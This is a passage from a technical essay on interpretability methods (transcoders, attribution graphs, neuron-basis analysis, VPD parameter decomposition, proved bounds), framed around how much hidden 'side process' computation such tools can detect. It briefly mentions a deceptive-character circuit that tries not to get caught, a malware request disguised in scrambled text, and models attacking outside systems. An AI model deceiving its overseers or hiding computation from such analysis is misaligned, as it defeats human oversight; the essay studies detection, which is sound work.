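JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The cross-layer transcoder writes across layers because models often amplify the same signal in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1.

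Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The research model's 10-million-feature transcoder used 88 features per token and had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. Haiku's 30-million-feature transcoder used 235 per token and had an error of 21.7 per cent.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. The test was hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, an error of about a ninth per layer grew into disagreement on half of these tokens, because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

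To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the errors as they go:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation scales and the output of every MLP.
2. Run the transcoder on the recorded activations and note which features are active at each token.
3. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output. Add the difference back as a constant, the error node.
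4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values.

The error nodes guarantee that this "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. The outputs would match even if the transcoder had no active features, because the error nodes would then hold the entire output of every MLP.

Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the path from one feature to the next is linear. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ therefore has a definite weight,

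$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ the strength of the connection. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to its activation before the threshold. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since the method has no account of how they arose.

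One graph shows how the 18-layer model abbreviates the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG". Features for each of the last three words activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and these activate features for saying "DAG". When the experimenters suppressed the features for one word in the original model, the corresponding letter features weakened.

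### Two scores, worked by hand

Ameisen and colleagues summarise a graph with two scores based on influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes. The influence $s_i$ of node $i$ is its entry in the output token's row of $B$, and the output itself counts as 1.

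The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the input tokens and not to error nodes:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}}s_i}{\sum_{\text{tokens}}s_i+\sum_{\text{errors}}s_i}$$

The graph completeness score looks at each step separately. Let $e_t$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes. Then

$$G=\frac{\sum_t s_t(1-e_t)}{\sum_t s_t},$$

where $t$ runs over the features and the output, which are the only nodes with inputs.

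Take a graph with one input token, an early feature P, a late feature Q, an output and two error nodes.

| Target | Raw edges into it | Rescaled shares | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Q +3, P −1, error +1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 |
| Q | P +3, error −1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.6 |
| P | token +2 | 1 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65 |

The token's influence is 0.65, and that of the two error nodes is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. The replacement score is therefore 0.65. The completeness score is

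$$G=\frac{1\times0.8+0.6\times0.75+0.65\times1}{1+0.6+0.65}=\frac{1.9}{2.25}\approx0.84 .$$

(Here too the choice of total matters. If the signs had stayed in, the error node feeding the output would have supplied a third of its net input instead of a fifth.)

The two scores differ because one error anywhere along a path spoils the whole path for $R$ but only one step for $G$. In a chain where every step takes 20 per cent of its input from error nodes, $G$ is 0.8 whatever the length, while $R$ is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four. In general, if $L=\sum_t s_t$ is the average number of steps back from the output to a token or an error node, the definitions give

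$$1-G=\frac{1-R}{L}.$$

This helps interpret the scores that Ameisen and colleagues give for one example, a prompt about patent examiners that ends in "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer ones 0.37, but their completeness scores were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The formula puts the average path at about two steps for the cross-layer graph and nearly three for the per-layer one, so most of the improvement in replacement score on this prompt comes from shorter paths rather than from explaining more. The toy network discussed below suggests that shorter paths are sometimes not a better description of the network.

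Software prunes each graph before anyone reads it, and the removed nodes count as errors. For another invented acronym, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. So part of what counts as unexplained is material that the software could describe but a person would have no time to read.

### What has no node

Both scores divide by influence on one output token. An active feature or error node with no path to that token has no influence on it, so it drops out of both fractions. Both scores can therefore equal 1 however large a side process the network runs. The quantities $1-R$ and $1-G$ measure the undescribed part of the computation that does affect the answer, so they don't bound the amount of unrelated computation.

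The discarded features are more useful for that purpose. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes but loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, so most of the readable activity on a prompt has little to do with the token being explained. If the transcoder has features for a side process, they should be among the discarded ones, along with weak contributors and features that prepare for later tokens.

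*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of such preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, and suppressing them there changed the last word. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and they couldn't tell which from the graphs. Anyone who searched the features for a hidden process and found none would face the same ambiguity.

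Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out why a head attended to a particular token. It records only what information the head moved from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally" but omits the induction itself, which is the search for the earlier "Aunt".

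The omission is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on option B but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. The method takes the attention pattern as given, so no error node represents the missing step and the completeness score doesn't fall. Anthropic researchers later extended the method by writing each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to, plus an error term. This recovers part of what the graph leaves out, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

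Inactive features have no node either, even when the answer depends on their being inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but an ordinary graph doesn't include those features.

When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the experimenters couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, so a process that responds to rare inputs would be among the hardest to see.

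Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say the explanation covers a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Pretraining compute recovered

One can also ask what the reconstruction error costs the model. Researchers put the autoencoder's copy $\hat x$ in place of $x$, measure the new loss, and find the amount of training compute $C'$ at which the original model would have had that loss. If the original took compute $C$, then

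$$\text{pretraining compute recovered}=\frac{C'}{C},\qquad\text{where } L(C')=L_{\text{with copy}} .$$

By this measure, the GPT-4 dictionary that OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao built in 2024 recovered 10 per cent. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, Bushnaq (2024) wrote that a single autoencoder of that time, at a single layer, usually recovered less than a tenth or a hundredth.

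This scale can give a very different result from loss recovered, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's loss is $1+C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute as a multiple of the amount the model used. Its loss is then 2.0, and with a tenth of the compute it would be 2.12. Suppose also that setting the layer's activations to zero raises the loss to 10. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.12 then recovers $(10-2.12)/(10-2)$, or 98.5 per cent, of the loss but only 10 per cent of the compute. Gao replied to Bushnaq that a zero-ablation baseline gives misleadingly large numbers and that the loss in effective compute is the better measure. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team at the time, agreed in principle but noted that the right scaling curve is hard to find for a real model, and preferred to report the plain rise in loss.

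If the discarded part of the activations had nothing to do with predicting text, discarding it would not raise the loss. Spoofing may account for some of the rise, since $\hat x$ is not quite an activation the later layers ever receive, but the rest is evidence that the error contains things the model uses. The missing 90 per cent is therefore not an estimate of unrelated computation.

### What the error consists of

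Researchers call the unreconstructed part "dark matter". Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied it in 2024 by trying to predict an autoencoder's error from its input activations. A linear map predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of the token-to-token variation in its length. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

This fits a systematic weakness of the autoencoder better than it fits random noise or a separate process that varies independently of the text. The half of the error that no linear map could predict seemed to differ in kind. It contained fewer features that a larger dictionary might learn, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. But it accounted for a proportional share of the rise in loss, so it also matters for prediction. Letting the autoencoder use the output of autoencoders in earlier layers reduced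 this unpredictable half somewhat. Some later transcoder designs include a linear path alongside the features, which can absorb the predictable part without using features for it.

Even when the error is low, readable features need the same comparison with an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues list sparse autoencoders, along with circuit discovery, among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

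### A perfect score from the wrong computation

A transcoder can also have no error at all and still misdescribe the network. Take a network with hand-set weights and four inputs, each +1 or −1, that determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

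One of the first two neurons outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of the last two neurons outputs 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The single neuron in the second layer adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only when both pairs differ.

When researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer. Four features each respond to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and write that answer directly into the second layer's output. Because there is no reconstruction error, a graph of this transcoder would have no error nodes, and its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1 even though it would omit the second step.

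The shortcut only works on the inputs used for training. One shortcut feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, is 1 on $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 0 on the other fifteen training inputs. On $(2,-1,1,1)$, which is not a training input, the original network outputs 1 because its first neuron has activation 2 and the second layer subtracts 1. The four shortcut features all output 0 on this input.

Training favours such shortcuts because the sparsity penalty comes mainly from switching a feature on. A feature that already writes a vector $d_1$ to one layer can write $d_2$ to another with little extra penalty, since the penalty depends on the combined length $\sqrt{\|d_1\|^2+\|d_2\|^2}$. If the two vectors have equal length, their combined length is about 1.4 times the length of one, rather than twice. Using a separate feature in the later layer would add more to the penalty.

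Real models show signs of this. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as the later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, with a cross-layer transcoder nearly all the direct contributions to the top token came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders they were spread evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in these models, but it suggests that some of the shorter paths that improved the replacement score on the "telephone" prompt may have skipped steps the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show even if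 the model does it.

Experiments on the original network can catch such errors. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but some of that agreement is expected because, with attention frozen, the experiment's setup almost guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph. The real test is whether the graph correctly predicts effects two or more steps away.

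In a broader comparison, the local replacement model and the original were disturbed in the same way, and the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical). The discrepancies compounded over more layers, and larger dictionaries, which have more features, did slightly worse. So adding features reduces the measured error without making the mechanism more accurate.

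### Is full decomposition worth pursuing?

Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to account for everything in a network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how these work together, but it now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

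Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency, because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and the team increasingly has to investigate real incidents, such as attacks by models on outside computer systems. It has also proved difficult to explain the mechanisms completely, while tools that turn internal activity into text have progressed faster. These tools may help to find a side process, but they don't provide a total from which to calculate how much computation remains unexplained.

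Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that researchers turned to autoencoders because they misread their early evidence. A neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars became the standard example of a neuron that detects unrelated things. Cammarata now attributes most such cases to ordinary growth. For example, a neuron that detects "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last layer of InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence, had almost no readable neurons. After changes to the architecture, with the size and training data held constant, 99 to 100 per cent were readable.

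A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

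If neurons are interpretable, using them as the graph's units removes an important part of the measurement problem. A graph that includes every neuron has no reconstruction error in its MLPs and can't contain shortcuts that the network doesn't use. Error returns only when the analyst drops the weakly active neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons above an activation threshold did worse than transcoders on every measure they tried. But when more recent circuit searches counted activations inside the MLP instead of the MLP's outputs, they found circuits of neurons as small and as faithful as those made of autoencoder features.

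*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measures how many neurons can be dropped. It uses a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, called experts, and keeps only the most active neurons at each token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. The true share kept is somewhat higher, because one expert that runs on every token stayed intact. The rise in loss is also not negligible, since on the invented scaling curve above it would correspond to a model with about a third of the training compute.

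inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number needed rose about twentyfold. Whether larger models are becoming easier to account for therefore depends on whether one cares about the share or about the number of things left to read.

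For side processes, it matters more whether one neuron does two unrelated things on the same input, because the upper bound $n-u$ counts a neuron as fully accounted for once it serves the task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it makes the same contribution in two unrelated subjects. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Superposition is therefore a smaller threat to the bound than it had seemed, at least on ordinary inputs and for concepts that the readout can detect.

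Critics object more to the conclusion than to the neuron counts. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because describing when each neuron is active does not explain how the neurons work together.

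Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, and so 3.3 million poles. The 2 to 4 per cent not yet understood still amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. A side process could also consist entirely of neurons that are already understood. Each could have one clear job, such as counting or comparing dates, and an analyst who had labelled them all correctly would still have to notice that together they did something the task doesn't require.

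## Splitting the weights and ablating adversarially

Neurons are still a coarse unit, since a task may use only a few of each neuron's connections, as in Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into smaller pieces and identifies which ones the network needs for each token.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of the method, Goodfire's adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD builds on attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and on stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which was introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and tests pieces by ablating them at random. Both earlier methods worked mainly on toy networks. VPD adds a search for the most damaging ablations.

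### Rank-one pieces

A weight matrix $W$ turns a list of activations $x$ into $Wx$. VPD writes each matrix as a sum:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Piece $c$ turns $x$ into $u_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$, which is $u_c$ scaled by how far $x$ points along $v_c$, so the output is zero when $x$ is perpendicular to $v_c$. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. The Delta term $\Delta$ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces, so adding it to the pieces always gives the original matrix exactly. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. One piece of an attention matrix can also span several heads.

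Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing one. Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three versions, gives APD's criteria in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview. The pieces must sum to the original network, each run should use as few of them as possible, and each piece should be simple. Without the last criterion, the whole network could count as a single piece.

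### Causal importance and removal in any combination

VPD gives every piece a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. Removing all or part of a piece at a position where $g=0$ should not change the network's output, while a piece with $g=1$ has to stay. The test compares outputs at every position, so a piece that affects only the outputs at later positions still counts as needed.

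A second network, trained together with the pieces, uses the original network's activations to predict each piece's importance. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million weights, compared with 28 million in the matrices it labels.

To test the importances, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1,$$

so a piece with $g=1$ stays at full strength and a piece with $g=0$ can have any strength from 0 to 1. The Delta term always has an importance of 0. The ideal is that the output stays the same for every possible choice of the $r_c$.

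To see how strict this is, suppose that pieces A and B are in different matrices and cancel each other, so that the logit of the right answer is $2+3m_A-3m_B$.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

Removing A and B together leaves the logit at 2, so a test that removes all the unneeded pieces at once would classify both as unneeded. VPD also has to account for the last two rows, and it can keep the logit near 2 only by giving both pieces an importance close to 1.

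This is the cautious choice, since each piece does affect the output, but it counts a pair that jointly contributes nothing as serving the task. It also still leaves out backup copies. In the ten-unit network from the background section, giving units 1 to 4 an importance of 1 and the rest 0 meets the requirement, because with unit 4 in place the answer stays right whatever happens to its copies, units 5 and 6. Those two working copies are then counted in the remainder, with the idle units and the side process.

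The demand is strict mainly because a decomposition could otherwise reproduce a network perfectly and have nothing to do with how it works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each training text gets its own invented set of weights, which gives the right output on that text and is marked as needed only there. One more component, never marked as needed, makes up the difference from the real weights. This lookup table passes if only the needed component is kept and the rest are always removed. It fails once the other components can come back in any combination, because they disrupt the output.

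The demand also lets us combine explanations of single texts into explanations of many. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on one text and a second set accounts for the output on another, a network made from both sets should still give the right output on both texts.

One experiment supports the claim that VPD avoids inventing pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with half, one, two and four times the usual number of available pieces, and it used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time. Transcoders given larger dictionaries used nearly all the extra features. So VPD's total, unlike a transcoder's, doesn't depend on how many units the researcher allows.

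### Five losses

Nobody can test every combination of masks, so VPD trains on samples. Its loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}+\beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\Delta}$$

$N$ is the number of token positions in a batch, and $s_c=\sum g_c^{\,p}$ is the sum of piece $c$'s importances over the batch, each raised to the power $p$.

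| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ | KL divergence from the original output under masks chosen to make it as large as possible | 0.5 |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}$ | the same divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ | $\frac1N\sum_c s_c$, roughly the number of pieces in use per token | 0.0002 |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}$ | $\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$, which penalises pieces in frequent use | 0.0001 |
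| $\mathcal L_{\Delta}$ | the mean squared entry of the Delta terms | 10,000,000 |

The power $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, even an importance of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.16, so small values tend to drop to zero.

The frequency term favours splitting unrelated mechanisms into separate pieces, even when they could fit into one. Suppose a piece does two unrelated jobs, each on a different 16 of 64 tokens, so it is used 32 times. If it is split in two, each new piece is used 16 times and $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ stays the same. But the frequency term is lower after the split, because $2\times16\log_2 17\approx131$ is less than $32\log_2 33\approx161$.

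The coefficient on $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ largely determines how many pieces count as needed. Too high a value ruins the match with the original network, while too low a value leaves too many pieces in use. Bushnaq and colleagues list it among the settings that take the most tuning. The share of weights in use therefore depends partly on how much accuracy researchers choose to give up, much as the size of a circuit found by ACDC depends on its threshold.

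### The 2.1 per cent and what it costs

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the token embeddings, which hold more than half of the parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At a typical token position, 205 pieces had an importance above zero. That is 2.1 per cent of the alive pieces, or an average of eight or nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

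The same 205 pieces are 0.5 per cent of all those available. They are about 3 per cent of the pieces needed at least once per million tokens, a stricter test of being alive. And the figure applies to one token at a time. Over the whole body of text, the network needs every living piece somewhere. If a side process never affected any output, its pieces would have an importance of zero everywhere, so they would count as dead and drop out of the denominator. (Most dead pieces are probably just spare capacity, given how little the number in use changed when more were available.)

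The table gives the network's loss on new text with different pieces kept, always without the Delta terms, and the pretraining compute recovered in each case.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each piece at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
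| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 pieces correspond to the loss of 2.94. A rise of 0.23 means that the correct next token gets about a fifth less probability, on a geometric average. The compute figures look worse because the model had trained on about 52 billion tokens, a great many for its size, and its loss was barely falling by the end. Even the 0.01 rise in loss from dropping the Delta terms is equivalent to losing 18 per cent of the compute. The GPT-4 dictionary scored similarly while replacing only one layer, whereas VPD replaces every layer here, but the two models are so different that the comparison is loose.

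The table also shows that the pieces with zero importance affect the model's predictions. Restoring them at random strengths lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, and restoring them in full lowers it to 2.72. Almost all of the shortfall therefore comes from pieces that VPD had classed as unneeded, so the 2.1 per cent figure undercounts what the model uses to predict text.

A piece can also be active without being needed. One query piece in the second layer responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It affects the output only if it matches a key earlier in the text, usually "it" or "there", as in "there is". After "she is", the piece is usually just as active but doesn't affect the output. On that token it looks like a side process, and we can tell that it isn't one only from tokens where it does affect the output.

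### Searching for the worst ablation

The strictest test is a search for the combination of masks that changes the output most. The search starts from some setting of the $r_c$ and repeatedly adjusts all of them in the direction that most increases the KL divergence from the original output. It can alter only what VPD has classed as unneeded, and each piece has one setting for a whole batch of 128 texts.

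The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A network that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would score less than 11, so some combination of supposedly unneeded pieces makes the network far worse than uniform guessing. Setting every weight in the decomposed matrices to zero gives 67.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be much more robust, but they argue that requiring complete robustness is too strict. Under superposition, the mechanisms not in use on a given token still add a little noise. If 10,000 of them each raise or lower a logit by 0.01 at random, together they typically shift it by about 1. But if a search removes the roughly 5,000 that lower it, the rest raise it by about 50, which can ruin the answer even though each mechanism has a negligible effect.

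Sharing one setting across a batch is meant to prevent this, since noise that pushes the model towards a wrong answer on one text will usually not do so on the other 127. A flaw that shows up on many texts at once is more likely to be a fault in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of removing the pieces a model needs for biology. The edited model should behave as before on other subjects, and the removed pieces are very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text.

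They have not settled how much robustness to require, and suggest asking which ablations people will want to perform, and on what data. They also concede that the unused mechanisms in the noise example contribute slightly to the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful.

This standard is sensible for editing a model but works less well for measuring a remainder, where the aim is to identify the pieces that have nothing to do with the output. A piece that seems unneeded after 20 steps of search may turn out, after 160, to belong to a combination whose ablation severely damages the output, and the method has no rule for when to stop searching.

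### Subnetworks chosen without an adversary

The same search casts doubt on small circuits. On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. The first kept as few pieces as possible while "her" remained likely. The second also required "her" to stay likely under random and adversarial masks.

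| | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces found | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with the other pieces removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| With the others at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| With the others set adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The six also work for "The lady lost". However, the subnetwork is more confident than the full model, which suggests that something is missing, even though it would be a success by the usual standards of circuit research. The full model has other pathways that favour other words, and the six pieces do not suppress them.

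Random ablation wasn't enough to fix this. A search with random masks and no adversary found 14 pieces, but an adversary still pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

The gentler test can be misleading, as it was on a bracket-closing prompt. The model gives the right closing bracket a probability of 0.547, and a search with an adversary found 158 pieces, some of which carry the output of the second layer's attention. When those pieces were removed from the 158 and everything else was left out as well, the bracket still had a probability of about 1, as if that layer's attention didn't matter. Removing the same pieces from the intact model cut the probability to 0.015. The adversarial test gave a similar probability, 0.021.

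Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that much of the literature on circuits probably underestimates how many parts are involved, since it rarely uses an adversary. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from a handful of prompts in one small model, but it fits the earlier finding that IOI circuits can favour the right name more strongly than the whole network does. The figure of 150 may be too high, because the adversary here works on a single prompt and can exploit that prompt's noise. Some of the 150 pieces may be there only to counter that noise. The true number for this prediction presumably lies between 6 and 150, and the bracket example suggests it is well above 6.

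### Mechanisms in use on every token

VPD looks for pieces that most tokens don't need. In *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the forum thread that announced the method, a commenter worried that the most important mechanisms may be needed more often than that. Circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught might be used on one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but far more often after later training if they drove dangerous behaviour.

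According to the reply in the thread, VPD can find mechanisms in constant use. In the second layer, a query piece needed on 96.7 per cent of tokens and a key piece needed on 99.8 per cent together make several attention heads attend to recent words. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention in every head that had it. The reply conceded that VPD would have difficulty separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token, or separating two circuits that were always used together.

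A line of algebra shows why. Two pieces can always be rewritten as two others with the same sum:

$$u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top}=\tfrac12(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^{\top}+\tfrac12(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^{\top}$$

If the network needs both original mechanisms on every token, two pieces are in constant use whether the pieces are the originals or mixtures of them, and neither minimality term in the loss is lower for the originals. The count of pieces in use would still be right, but an analyst would be trying to interpret blends of two mechanisms, so this is more of a problem for recognising a process than for measuring its size.

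Very rare mechanisms pose the opposite problem, because a piece needed on fewer than one token in a million counts as dead, however important it is on those tokens.

### Attention without weights, and larger models

Counting pieces can also understate the computation in attention layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which used SPD to recover the two-step copying mechanism of induction heads in a small transformer, points out that an attention head keeps working even when none of its query and key pieces are in use. Every attention score is then zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the text and still moves information.

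A better reason to believe in the pieces is that changing one can have the expected effect. Bushnaq and colleagues took a piece the model uses at the start of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. However, they had picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

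Whether the method works on larger models is disputed. The announcement described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method that ties the pieces to features in the activations, reports that VPD's pieces in larger models were uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing. This result comes from a competitor, but Bushnaq and colleagues report decomposing full language models of only two and four layers.

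## Bounds that can be proved

Bushnaq and colleagues found a more damaging ablation with each extra round of adversarial search, so their result depends on when they stopped. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every case, including untested ones.

Suppose a network answers 10,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly. The claim that it is nearly always right on such inputs is an estimate. The sample also supports a statistical guarantee that, with 95 per cent confidence, the network's error rate on such inputs is below 0.03 per cent, because a network with a higher rate would very probably have made a mistake. A bound proved from the weights has no chance of being wrong. Most of the numbers in the earlier sections are estimates. The sampling bound on how badly a circuit can fail is one of the few guarantees, and it is statistical.

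### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive proofs from accounts of how a network works. They write a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and they prove once that for every network $M$ of the same design

$$C(M)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,f\big(l,M(t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is a random input, $l$ is its correct answer, and $f$ is 1 if the network answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Running $C$ on a particular network therefore gives a proved lower bound on its accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations $C$ performs, and its tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy.

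A program that always returns 0 as a lower bound on a network's accuracy is very short, but the bound is uninformative. A program that tries every input gives the exact accuracy, but it would take far too long to run for any realistic network. An explanation of the network should make it possible to write a short program with a tight bound, so Gross and colleagues judge explanations by the program's length and the bound's tightness.

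The program assumes the worst case for the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing, its empirical counterpart, fills the same parts with random values.

### The largest of four numbers

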